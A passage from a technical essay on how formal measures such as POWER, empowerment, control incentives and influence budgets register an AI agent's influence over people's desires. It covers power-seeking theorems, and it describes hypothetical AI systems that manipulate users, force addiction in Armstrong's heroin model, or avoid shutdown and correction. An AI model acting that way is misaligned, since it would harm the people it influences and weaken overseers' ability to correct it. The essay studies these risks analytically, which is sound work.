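Adding goals to the state changes only the spectator rows. When the agent converts a person who decides the outcome, the desire and the outcome change together, so the agent still chooses between two final states. The change helps if the agent has several routes to the same outcome. An agent that can either convert the person or lock them out of Y can reach three final states, so the agent's POWER is 3/4. The third state is the one where the locked-out person ends up with X but still wants Y. In the pizza example, the friend who learns to make the others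 crave anchovies now gains POWER too, because eating an anchovy pizza with people who crave it is a new final state.

### How many desires are there?

The table gives the spectator two possible attitudes, but a modeller could just as easily use a ten-point scale. With k possible attitudes and two outcomes, an agent with full control can reach 2k final states, so its POWER is 2k/(2k + 1) and its empowerment is log₂(2k).

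| Desires in the model (k) | POWER, control of the desire only | POWER, control of desire and outcome | Empowerment, control of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 2 bits |
| 10 | 10/11 | 20/21 | 4.3 bits |
| 100 | 100/101 | 200/201 | 7.6 bits |

The agent and the spectator are the same in every row, and only the set of attitudes in the model changes. An agent that decides between X and Y but can't affect the spectator has a POWER of 2/3, even if X and Y are matters of life and death. An agent that can change only the spectator's mood has a higher POWER, 10/11, when the model includes ten attitudes.

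A modeller can limit this effect by choosing a different goal distribution. Suppose each goal has one random reward for the outcome, with weight 1 − w, and a separate one for the desire, with weight w. If the modeller distinguishes k desires, POWER with full control is (1 − w) · 2/3 + w · k/(k + 1), which never exceeds 2/3 + w/3 for any k. With w at 0.1, the limit is 0.7. The modeller then has to choose w, which represents how much possible agents care about other people's minds and largely determines how much the score can rise from influence over a mind.

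Empowerment is partly protected from the modeller's choice of how finely to divide attitudes, because it counts only differences that the agent can produce reliably. Suppose the attitudes are 30 marks on a circle, and each attempt to produce one lands at random on the intended mark or one of its two neighbours. Empowerment over the attitude is then log₂(30/3), or 3.3 bits, the same as for ten attitudes that the agent can produce exactly. If the modeller doubles the number of marks, the same scatter covers six marks instead of three, and empowerment is still log₂(60/6), or 3.3 bits. POWER with independent draws lacks this protection. As the marks multiply, each attempt averages over more random rewards, and POWER eventually falls towards 1/2.

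The problem also arises outside toy examples. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) built assistants that help people by increasing their empowerment. In a grid, they could count the distinct states a person could reach, but they note that counting becomes meaningless in a continuous space. They used the variance of the final states instead, which worked well enough to help people land a simulated spacecraft. But variance depends on the units, so an attitude scored from 0 to 10 has 100 times the variance of the same attitude scored from 0 to 1.

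### A mind and a dial

Suppose the spectator has ten possible attitudes, and the model also includes a dial with ten positions that isn't connected to anything. An agent that can turn the dial but can't affect the spectator has a POWER of 10/11 and 3.3 bits of empowerment. An agent that can change the spectator's attitude but can't turn the dial gets the same scores, because neither formula depends on which part of the state is a mind.

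*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which a human has more empowerment with useless controls than with the ability to attain their goal. A robot decides what the human can do over three steps, and the human has one of four goals. Under one policy, the human can flip any of seven switches, none of which matters to any of the goals. Each step offers eight choices, including doing nothing, so three steps give 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy, the switches are frozen and the human can attain whichever goal they have. They can attain one of four goals at one of three times, or none at all, which makes 13 possible histories and 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the human's empowerment would therefore choose the switches. This example concerns a human's power,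 not an agent's influence over a human, but the same problem applies to influence because it comes from counting possible outcomes regardless of whether they matter to anyone's goals.

If a modeller leaves the dial out, the measure will respond only to influence over minds, because the modeller chose in advance to model only minds.

### Which way the person moved

One agent can make a contented spectator miserable, and another can make a miserable spectator contented. Each can also leave the spectator alone, so both have a POWER of 2/3 and an empowerment of 1 bit. Swapping the labels "approves" and "disapproves" turns one case into the other, but neither the independent uniform reward draws used for POWER nor the formula for empowerment depends on those labels. The scores also don't show whether an agent moved the spectator towards or away from the agent's own view.

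Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for what they call goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. In their smallest example, the person has one of two goals and attains it 90 per cent of the time. The remaining attempts fail in the same way for both goals, and goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the two successful outcomes are swapped, so that pursuing either goal produces the outcome the other one needed, the person never gets what they want, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. No statistic that ignores which outcome satisfies which goal can guarantee that people attain their goals.

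The modeller can make the score distinguish approval from disapproval by giving more weight to goals that favour approval. But the score then depends on which attitudes the modeller thinks agents are likely to want in others, and an equally reasonable modeller might choose the opposite weights.

### Which desire does the person have?

A desire variable also needs a value, and behaviour alone doesn't determine it. Suppose someone always presses the button for Y. They may want Y and know which button to press, want X and confuse the buttons every time, or press Y out of habit and not care. A model could record three different desires for the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the general point in 2018 that observed behaviour cannot be split uniquely into what a person wants and how well they pursue it unless the observer assumes something about one or the other.

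Even strong assumptions about how a person chooses actions may leave their goal uncertain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random one-step situations in which a person with one of five goals always took the action most likely to achieve it. Identifying the goal would take 2.3 bits, but an observer who saw only the outcome learned about 0.5 bits on average. Most of the shortfall arose because actions led to outcomes partly by chance. In a third of the situations, the same action was also best for two goals, so the person's action could not have shown which of the two they had.

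Merging all desires that produce the same behaviour seems to solve this and would also fix k, but it undoes the repair in the spectator's case. The spectator's approval and disapproval both produce no behaviour, so merging leaves a single desire. The POWER of an agent that can change only the spectator's attitude then returns to 1/2, the result the repair was supposed to change. The modeller could ask the spectator how they feel, since an answer is a kind of behaviour, but an agent that is good at influencing people might change the answer without changing the attitude.

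### Desires about desires

A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) places such preferences, about which motives should govern one's actions, in a layer of the mind it calls identity. An agent that changes these preferences has surely influenced the person, so a modeller who records desires has reason to record these preferences too.

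Each further level doubles the number of final states. Suppose the agent controls the outcome, the spectator's attitude to it, and whether the spectator is glad to have that attitude. There are eight final states, so POWER is 8/9 and empowerment is 3 bits. If the modeller adds whether the spectator is glad to be glad, the figures become 16/17 and 4 bits. Real people presumably run out of such attitudes after two or three levels, but the formulas set no limit, so the modeller has to choose one.

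### The channel to the person

Another kind of repair singles out the variable that concerns the person, instead of adding it to everything else the agent might control. For empowerment, this means changing where the signal is received. *Transfer empowerment* is the most information that one agent's actions could carry to another agent:

T = max over p(a) of I(a ; v)

Here a is the agent's action, v is some feature of the other party at a later time, and I is the information that a and v carry about each other.

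Researchers have made different choices for v. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), which is about computer-controlled opponents in games, uses the other party's sensor readings. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, use the other party's next action. They reason that one can affect what somebody senses just by rearranging their surroundings, whereas an effect on their action normally has to pass through their own decision. The same formula works if v is the desire variable:

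| What the agent can do | Bits to the outcome | Bits to the person's action | Bits to the desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make requests that an independent person ignores | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make requests that an obedient person follows | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lock an independent person out of Y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Convert an independent person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change a spectator's attitude | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column separates changing what people want from giving them orders or taking away their options. POWER with outcome-only goals and empowerment over outcomes each give all three the same score. Transfer empowerment also attributes the influence to the agent that has it, which the model of Shah and colleagues does not do directly.

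A dial is no longer a problem, because the designer has named the variable that matters, but most of the other faults remain. Full control over k possible desires gives log₂ k bits, so the score still depends on how finely the model divides desires. The score also doesn't show whether a change was good or bad. Van der Heiden and colleagues point out that empowerment does not measure whether the other party's reaction is good, and they rely on an ordinary task reward to select useful reactions.

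They also had a different aim, which was to train software agents that adjust to their partners. They rewarded each agent for being open to influence, and the agents earned more reward in training. A high score for openness means good coordination in a team of robots, but it might mean gullibility in a human listener.

### Whether influence pays

An agent may be able to change someone's mind but have no reason to. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies such reasons using a *causal influence diagram*, which marks the agent's decision and its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, and uses arrows to show what affects what. In one example, a recommender system chooses posts for a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect the number of clicks, which is the system's utility. The designers want the system to suit the user's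 interests without using polarising posts to make the user's clicks more predictable.

The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over the user's opinions if its effect on them matters to the clicks. The test, applied to a person's desire D, takes a best policy and keeps its action, but lets D take the value it would have had if the agent had taken some other action a. There is an incentive if, for every best policy,

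E[ U with D as it would be under a ] ≠ E[ U ]

where U is utility and E is the expected value.

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if the independent person chooses X and 0 if they choose Y. It can either convert the person, so that they want X instead of Y, or leave them alone. Its best policy is to convert them. If everything else stays the same but the person has the desire they would have had if left alone, they choose Y and the agent's utility is 0. The agent therefore has a control incentive over the person's desire. It would have no such incentive if it could only lock the person out of Y, or if it cared only about outcomes and the person were a spectator, whose desires don't affect the outcome.

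Designers can often check whether an incentive is possible without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to utility. Dividing the desires more finely doesn't create such a chain, so this test avoids the counting fault. But it gives only a yes or no answer, and the designer has to know the agent's goal and draw the diagram correctly. A diagram with one node for all of a user's "opinions" can't show whether the incentive concerns the user's beliefs or desires.

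The definition can also miss an agent's incentive to change a person's desire when the agent has another method that works equally well. Suppose the agent can get X by converting the person or by locking them out of Y. The lock works whatever the person wants, so one of the agent's best policies gains nothing from the person's desire. The test requires a difference under every best policy, so the agent has no control incentive over the desire, although it may well choose conversion.

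An incentive also does not show what the agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives from intentions, which concern why an agent chose its policy. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if its best policies would benefit or suffer from control over that variable. An agent that wants Y and can convert the independent person therefore has a control incentive over that person's desire, even though its best policy is to leave the desire alone.

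### Rewards that bypass the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this analysis into a way of training agents. They divide the state into a robust part and a *delicate* part. A delicate part is one for which it is hard to write a suitable reward and which is easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The training method then works as follows:

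1. The designer chooses a default action or policy.
2. For each action the agent considers, the designer's model estimates how the delicate part would have developed under the default.
3. The agent receives the reward that its action would have earned if the delicate part had developed in that way.

An effect that reaches the reward only through the delicate part therefore earns nothing.

In the first test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. When the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to the person's position even though it gains nothing by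 changing it.

In the running example, such an agent gains nothing by converting the person, because its training reward is calculated as if the person still wants Y. It would still earn the full reward by locking the person out of Y, since the lock doesn't work by changing the person's desire. To prevent this, the designer would have to mark the person's options as delicate too. Subtracting the path-specific reward from the ordinary one could also measure how much an action relies on influence over the person's desire. With a reward of 1 for X and 0 for Y, the difference is 1 for conversion and 0 for the lock.

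Their second test used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and the system earned a point for each click. Farquhar and colleagues marked the users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that good recommendations may win loyalty. The users' preferences still drifted, though less than under ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

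That result shows the main limit of the method, which Farquhar and colleagues emphasise. An agent can still change people after its reason to do so is removed. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm, and proving stability is an open problem. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically, but they also describe a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising.

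The designer must also model how people's desires would have developed under the default. The designer cannot establish the path-specific effect from experiments alone, except for effects within a single time step, and so needs further assumptions. These assumptions are easy to make in a simulation but much harder to justify for real users.

### Layers and budgets

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the influence itself, whatever its motive. Their model has separate variables for the world, the person's beliefs and the person's preferences, θ, whereas Carroll and colleagues combined beliefs and preferences in a single "cognitive state". In Kanwal and Tran's model, a lie about the shop would change the beliefs variable, and a loss of the taste for mangoes would change θ. The preferences have four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The model also separates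 the AI system's actions from the interface that presents them, because designers and institutions control the interface.

They measure influence as a departure from a baseline:

Δ(t) = d( average θ at time t under the system's policy, average θ at time t under the baseline policy )

where d is some measure of distance. The sum of these gaps over time must stay within a budget, and no single gap may exceed a set limit. Kanwal and Tran describe the second rule as a limit on speed, but the formula limits the gap itself, so even a very slow change eventually reaches it. That closes the loophole of influence in many small steps.

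This measure registers influence over the spectator's goals and, as Dahl wanted, compares the result with what would otherwise have happened. Unlike POWER, it scores what a policy does to people, not what the agent could do to them. Taking the largest gap any available policy could produce would turn it into a measure of ability.

The numbers again depend on the scale. Suppose the agent wins a spectator's approval at once and keeps it for ten steps. This uses 10 units of the budget if disapproval counts as 0 and approval as 1, but 90 if they count as 1 and 10. Comparing averages can also hide large changes. Suppose love counts as +1, neutrality as 0 and hate as −1. An agent that makes a neutral spectator either love or hate the outcome, with equal probability, leaves the average at 0. The measured influence is therefore zero, although the spectator is certain to end up with a strong feeling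 that they would not otherwise have had.

Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch without experiments. They leave open how to define the layers, which distance to use, how large the budget should be and which baseline to choose. The baseline matters most where influence is the purpose of the interaction, as in teaching. For an AI tutor, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline. If a pupil would come to love mathematics equally under either tutor, the AI tutor's measured influence would then be zero, but it would be large if the baseline were no tutor.

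## What the power-seeking theorems say when preferences are part of the state

Turner and colleagues defined POWER to prove theorems showing that, in many environments, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open. When the state includes a person's desires, the theorems can be used to predict when an agent will settle what that person wants.

### Permutations, orbits and copies

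*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains the idea with Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can get a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal gives 10 points for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. Going left is best, but if we swap the points for death and the cherry, going right is best. A *permutation* is any such reshuffling of rewards among states, and the *orbit* of a goal is the set of all goals that reshuffling can produce. This orbit has six goals. Two give the 10 points to death and four give them to a fruit, so going right is best for most of them.

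The general theorem compares two actions, a and a′, in a state s. Let F(s, a) be the set of visit distributions the agent can produce if it starts with a, and let φ be a relabelling that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest alone. F(s, a) contains a copy of F(s, a′) if

φ · F(s, a′) ⊆ F(s, a)

In words, every future available after a′ becomes, once relabelled, a future available after a. Suppose also that no other action leads to the states that follow a or a′. Then, in the orbit of every goal,

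number of goals for which only a is optimal ≥ number for which only a′ is optimal

where "only" compares these two actions. The proof pairs goals off. If a goal makes a′ strictly better than a, relabelling its rewards with φ gives a goal that makes a strictly better than a′, and no two goals share a partner. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that a cannot lose, although it can tie.

The requirement that futures match step by step is strict. It is easier to meet for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, because only the states where it ends up have to match. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, and the remaining outcomes worth choosing involve different states, the larger set is optimal for at least as many goals in every orbit. An agent with several permanent states to choose from therefore tends not to end up in any given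 one of them. Shutdown is often a single permanent state, so Turner and colleagues expect most goals to favour avoiding it.

Turner and Tadepalli extend these results in two ways. First, if a set of outcomes B contains n separate copies of a set A, at least n times as many goals in each orbit favour B as favour A. In Pac-Man, each of the two fruits is a copy of death, and four goals favour fruit while two favour death. Second, the agent doesn't have to choose optimally, as long as its decision procedure is *retargetable*. This means that whenever some setting of its parameters leads it to choose A, permuting that setting can lead it to choose B instead. A procedure that always goes left doesn't qualify, but one that picks the worst outcome does, as does a satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes that are good enough. If "good enough" means at least 3 points, a satisficing Pac-Man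 is more likely to choose fruit than death for two of the six goals, and equally likely to choose either for the other four.

A learning system also has to discover an outcome before anyone can retarget it towards that outcome. The learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room in the game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing its reward cannot get it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable learners to be more retargetable. By the same reasoning, nobody can retarget a system towards changing people's minds if it has never discovered how.

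### Locking an attitude or leaving it open

In the spectator example, the spectator has k possible attitudes and the agent chooses between X and Y at the end. Before that, the agent can either lock the spectator's attitude at approval for good or leave it open and pick any of the k attitudes later. The agent can reach 2k final states if it leaves the attitude open, but only two of those if it locks it. The figures below come from applying the published theorems to this case by hand.

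With independent uniform rewards, each of the 2k final states is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The favourite includes approval with probability 2/2k, or 1/k. In that case the two actions tie, because an agent that leaves the attitude open can still choose approval later. Otherwise, only leaving it open is optimal. This happens with probability

1 − 1/k

which is 0.5 for two attitudes and 0.9 for ten, so the result depends, like POWER itself, on how finely the model divides attitudes. Locking is never the only optimal action.

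Turner and Tadepalli's count gives the same figure without assuming uniform rewards. Swapping approval with another attitude maps the two locked states to a different pair, and there are k − 1 such pairs among the states that locking rules out. So in each orbit, at least k − 1 times as many goals favour a state outside the lock as favour one inside it. If a goal gives all 2k states different rewards, exactly 1 − 1/k of its orbit favours only leaving the attitude open.

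If the goals are outcome-only, the two actions always tie, since the agent can choose between X and Y in either case. The theorem still holds, but it counts over whole orbits, and the orbit of an outcome-only goal contains goals of other kinds. With two attitudes, for example, the goal "1 for X and 0 for Y" assigns two 1s and two 0s to the four final states, and permutations can arrange them in six ways:

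| Final states with reward 1 | What the agent wants | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|
| X with approval, X with disapproval | X | Either |
| Y with approval, Y with disapproval | Y | Either |
| X with approval, Y with approval | Approval | Either |
| X with disapproval, Y with disapproval | Disapproval | Only leaving it open |
| X with approval, Y with disapproval | A spectator who likes X or dislikes Y | Either |
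| X with disapproval, Y with approval | A spectator who dislikes X or likes Y | Either |

Only the goals in the first two rows are outcome-only. A permutation that turns wanting X into wanting disapproval has to swap the rewards of "X with approval" and "Y with disapproval", which mixes outcomes with attitudes. Permutations that keep a goal outcome-only can swap X and Y as a whole or shuffle the attitudes within each outcome, but neither change gives the agent a reason to care about attitudes. With ten attitudes, the orbit of the same goal has 184,756 members, of which two are outcome-only and about 24 per cent favour leaving the attitude open.

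Turner and Tadepalli allow a modeller to restrict the goals to a plausible class and count only the goals in each orbit that belong to it. If the class contains only goals that depend on outcomes alone, the restricted orbit in the table has two goals, and the options tie under both. The inequality then becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true but gives no prediction.

An agent can change the spectator's attitude even when it ranks all attitudes equally. One of Turner and Tadepalli's procedures picks at random among equally good outcomes. An agent that wants X and applies this procedure to final states is equally likely to leave the spectator with any attitude. If there are ten attitudes, the spectator ends up with something other than approval nine times in ten. An agent that breaks ties by doing nothing would not have this effect.

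### Early and late

If goals can depend on people's desires, the theorems predict that most goals favour keeping those desires changeable early on. They also suggest that the agent will eventually settle them. Turner and colleagues point out that alternating forever between two states is never strictly better than staying in one of them, if the agent can stay in either permanently. An agent that cares about long-run reward therefore does at least as well by settling on one attitude for the spectator as by changing it back and forth.

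Locking an attitude early is a disadvantage only if the agent might lock the wrong one. An agent that knows its goal and can lock whichever attitude it likes best loses nothing by locking it at once, but it has a reason to wait if it might learn something useful first. The philosopher Christian Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that free information can only expand the set of lotteries available to an agent.

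Waiting can also reduce reward. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. With uniform rewards, the action that leads to less POWER is optimal two thirds of the time, because the other action is usually a detour. Similarly, if leaving the spectator's attitude open reduces reward even slightly, locking is better whenever the two options would otherwise tie. Locking approval is then the best action with probability 1/k, or one half with two attitudes.

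The prediction concerns timing and favours no particular desire, because relabelling the attitudes changes neither the theorems nor POWER. An agent that eventually makes people miserable fits the prediction as well as one that makes them content. To predict which an agent will do, we need to know something about its goal.

### Are the permuted goals likely?

Turner concludes from the theorems in his dissertation that a very intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most possible goals conflict with ours. He and his colleagues are more cautious in their joint paper, where they say the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the results fall well short of proving this. Even if an agent values keeping its options open, it may not value this enough to disempower humanity.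 He gives the example that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank to get it.

Thorstad also objects to counting permutations at all. An agent acts on the values it has, so the count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but this doesn't show that he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options makes most permutations favour crime without making him much more likely to commit a crime.

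This objection is especially strong when the permutations involve people's attitudes. Developers who train a system on human approval are much more likely to produce a goal that rewards approval than one that rewards disapproval. Suppose there are only these two attitudes, and every possible goal prefers approval whatever the outcome. If the agent can lock approval, doing so always ties with leaving the attitude open, so the probability that only leaving it open is optimal falls from 0.5 with uniform rewards to 0. If the agent can instead lock disapproval, doing so is never optimal, and the probability rises to 1.

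Thorstad reports a more general argument from Gallow that nobody can show that agents will seek power in a problematic sense without substantive assumptions about what they want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Gallow as holding that randomly selected desires bias agents towards certain choices but do not guarantee them. The spectator case supports him, since even the bias disappears when the goals are outcome-only.

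Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting every member of an orbit equally is an assumption, because designers may be more likely to specify some goals than others. They reply that designers who try to specify a good goal may still find it hard to avoid the ones that reward harmful power-seeking. Retargetability provides another reply. Developers want systems they can direct to many tasks, and a permutation can represent a reward change they could actually make.

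How far this second reply extends to desires depends on what the reward contains. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples from Montezuma's Revenge, the reward is a list of four weights, one for each kind of item the player can collect. Permuting the weights can only change which items the agent wants, such as a sword instead of a key. Likewise, if all the weights in a reward concern outcomes, permuting them never produces a goal about attitudes.

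Tarsney's defence assumes that we know nothing about an agent's goals. He argues that our probabilities should then be *symmetric*, so that permuted goals are equally likely, and *regular*, so that they rule out no region of possible goals. He proves that, under such probabilities, an agent is more likely than not to choose a strictly larger set of lotteries over a smaller set contained in it. Leaving the spectator's attitude open gives the agent such a larger set. But a distribution containing only outcome-only goals is not regular, so the proof does not cover it. With two attitudes, a goal is a list of four rewards, and outcome-only goals form a two-dimensional slice of that four-dimensional space.

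The prediction about desires therefore holds only if the agent's goals depend on people's attitudes without favouring any particular attitude. Training on approval makes goals more likely to depend on attitudes but less likely to be neutral between them. This makes Tarsney's assumption of ignorance hard to defend here, although it may be reasonable for an agent whose training we know nothing about.

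Even when an agent's goals are symmetric and regular, we can't always predict what it will prefer. Real persuasion usually shifts probabilities rather than locking anything in, and Tarsney shows that the best way to shift them can depend on how demanding the agent is. Suppose there are four final states, and an agent can either rule out one state and make the other three equally likely, or make one state three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with any state but one will end up in a state it likes with probability 1 if it rules out the bad state, and 5/6 if it takes the second option. For an agent that is happy with only one state, the probabilities are 1/3 and 1/2. If each of the four states combines an outcome with an attitude, we can't tell which kind of influence the agent will prefer without knowing more about its goals.

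### Dreamland

Thorstad's other main objection is to the way the theorems count states. Suppose that designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Thorstad thinks defenders can accept this, in which case designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would value all those states about equally, in which case counting states was also a poor guide to whether agents will avoid shutdown. He has some sympathy with the second response.

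The unconnected ten-position dial can also reverse the prediction about the spectator's attitude. Suppose that locking the attitude at approval lets the agent turn the dial, which otherwise stays where it is. With two attitudes, locking now allows 20 final states and leaving the attitude open allows four, with two states common to both. If rewards are independent and uniform, the probability that only locking is optimal is 18/22, or 0.82, and the probability that only leaving the attitude open is optimal is 2/22, or 0.09.

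A defender could avoid the problem by not counting goals or states. *The Veto Variable* treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the effect from premises about persistence instead of a distribution over goals. It concedes that knowing the direction of the effect without its size is enough to identify an incentive but not to predict behavior. Such an argument might apply to an overseer whose opinion determines whether the agent keeps running, but it doesn't apply to a spectator, who can't override anything.

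### Rivals for the same mind

Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents optimising for the long run will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad replies that they offer little argument for this, and reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans might reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. If the agent's goals depend on what people want, it has a further reason to keep people around, because it can't reach a final state that includes a person's approval if that person doesn't exist.

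Tarsney asks how far power is rivalrous, meaning that one agent's gain is another's loss. Power isn't rivalrous among the meek friends in his pizza example, but he thinks it must be, at least partly, when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

Influence over a spectator is rivalrous in this way if two agents want the spectator to have different attitudes and only one of them can lock it. Suppose there are two attitudes, and an agent can lock whichever it prefers. If it waits, a rival has an even chance of locking one first, without regard to the agent's goal, and the agent can then choose only between X and Y. With uniform rewards, locking at once gives the agent the best of four final states, worth 4/5 on average. Waiting gives it 1/2 × 4/5 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 0.73. Without the rival, both would be worth 4/5. The theorem no longer favours waiting, because an agent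 that waits can't be sure of reaching the states it could have locked in now.

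## Whether changing a person's goals reduces that person's power

The scores in the running example measure only the agent's power, but an agent that talks a person out of a goal may reduce that person's power. Whether a formula shows this loss depends on which goals it uses: every goal the person might have, the goal they have now, or the goal they had before the agent intervened.

### Four trains

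A person at a railway station can take a day trip to the seaside, the lake, the mountains or the city, and each destination is a possible goal. The person wants to go to the seaside until an agent persuades them to want the lake instead. The trains and the person's knowledge of the timetable stay the same. In a second version, the seaside train runs on only half the days, and by the time the person finds out whether it is running, it is too late to choose another train. The example is invented, and its figures come from applying the published formulas by hand.

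Heitzig and Potham's proposed measure, *goal-attainment power*, covers all four goals, whether or not the person has them. The *current-goal score* is the chance that the person attains the goal they have when they choose a train. The *initial-goal score* is the chance that they attain the goal they arrived with.

| Score | All trains run, before persuasion | All trains run, after | Seaside train unreliable, before | Seaside train unreliable, after |
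|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-attainment power | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.7 bits | 1.7 bits |
| Current-goal score | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Initial-goal score | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Persuasion never changes a person's goal-attainment power. It raises their current-goal score when they give up a difficult goal for an easy one, and it lowers their initial-goal score to zero because they now board the train to the lake.

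### Wanting what is easy

The current-goal score reflects people's interest in getting what they want, but it can also rise when they come to want less. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin ran into this problem while defining freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, his 1958 essay distinguished negative liberty, which concerns how many doors are open to a person, from positive liberty, which is more about going through the right doors for the right reasons. Berlin had first described negative liberty as the absence of obstacles to what a person desires. He later saw that on this definition people could become free by losing desires they could not satisfy, and a ruler could free his subjects by conditioning them to want less. He concluded that such conditioning might make people happier but not freer, and that open doors count whether or not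 anyone wants to go through them.

An AI system that tries to maximise the current-goal score would have a reason to do what Berlin's ruler does. *Heroin model*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, describes a system that does the same without planning to change what people want. The system can force heroin on a human, who will then desperately seek more, or leave the human alone, in which case they will make a moderate effort to avoid the drug. The system assumes that humans are rational and have fixed preferences that it cannot influence.

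At first the system knows little about humans except that they generally think heroin is bad, so it leaves the human alone. Then it learns exactly how the human would react to being forced to take heroin and to being left alone. If the human is rational, the only fixed preference that fits both reactions is to want heroin strongly after being forced to take it, and otherwise to want mildly to avoid it. Forcing heroin on the human and then supplying more would satisfy the strong preference, while leaving them alone would satisfy only the mild one. The system therefore forces heroin on them, so it behaves worse because its predictions improved. Further observation would not correct this, because a sufficiently complicated preference can make any behaviour look rational.

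A commenter on the post objects that the human's behaviour doesn't show how the two branches compare in value. The human never chooses whether the system forces heroin on them, so subtracting 1,000 from the value of everything that happens after the injection would predict the same actions. An addict might seek heroin desperately because having it is wonderful or because going without it is terrible. The commenter adds that addiction can make preferences harder to satisfy, for instance if addicts demand twice as much heroin as the system can provide. Armstrong's argument therefore needs a way to put the two branches on a common scale.

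The current-goal score has such a scale, because it is a probability. An addict whose supplier never fails scores 1, and somebody who wants to write a great novel scores much less. Despite the commenter's objection, a system that maximises this score could therefore still raise it by turning a person into an addict, provided the system can keep up the supply.

### Counting every goal a person might have

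Heitzig and Potham avoid this incentive by scoring all possible goals. They treat a goal g as a set of states in which the person has what they want. The person's capability C(s, g) is 1 if the current state s is one of them. It is 0 if s is a final state and not one of them. Otherwise

C(s, g) = γ · average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′

so C is the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted for delay. Goal-attainment power is then

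I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals. With no discounting, four certain goals give log₂ 4, or 2 bits. (Heitzig and Potham also require every state to satisfy some goal, which would add "being at the station". The example leaves that goal out.)

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so outcomes a person can't reliably bring about count for less. Heitzig and Potham favour 2. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. With ζ at 2, the certain outcomes give 1 + 1 = 2, or 1 bit. The coin tosses offer four outcomes, each reachable with probability 1/2, which gives 4 × 1/4 = 1, or 0 bits. Similarly, the unreliable seaside train adds 1/4 to the sum, bringing the total in that example to 3.25,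 or 1.7 bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. Under the most relevant axiom here, *neutrality*, power depends only on how many goals the person can attain with each level of capability, not on which goals they are. If the railway repaired the seaside line and the lake train became unreliable instead, the score would stay at 1.7 bits, even though the traveller who wants to go to the seaside would be better off.

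People's actual goals are hard to identify. A system that leaves them out and uses only a general model of human goals needs less data about each person and has fewer chances to misjudge that person. Leaving out actual goals also improves the system's incentives. A robot that maximises goal-attainment power gains nothing by getting the traveller to prefer the lake, and it has a reason to avoid creating addicts, because an addict who tried to pursue some other goal would attain it less often.

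This last effect arises because C depends on how the person would behave if they had the goal, mistakes included. Suppose the agent convinces the traveller that the lake train goes to the seaside and the seaside train goes to the lake. With that belief, a traveller who wanted the seaside would end up at the lake, and vice versa. Both capabilities fall to 0, and goal-attainment power falls from 2 bits to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Empowerment stays at 2 bits, because the traveller could still board any train. Goal-attainment power therefore registers some changes in people's beliefs, but not changes in their goals.

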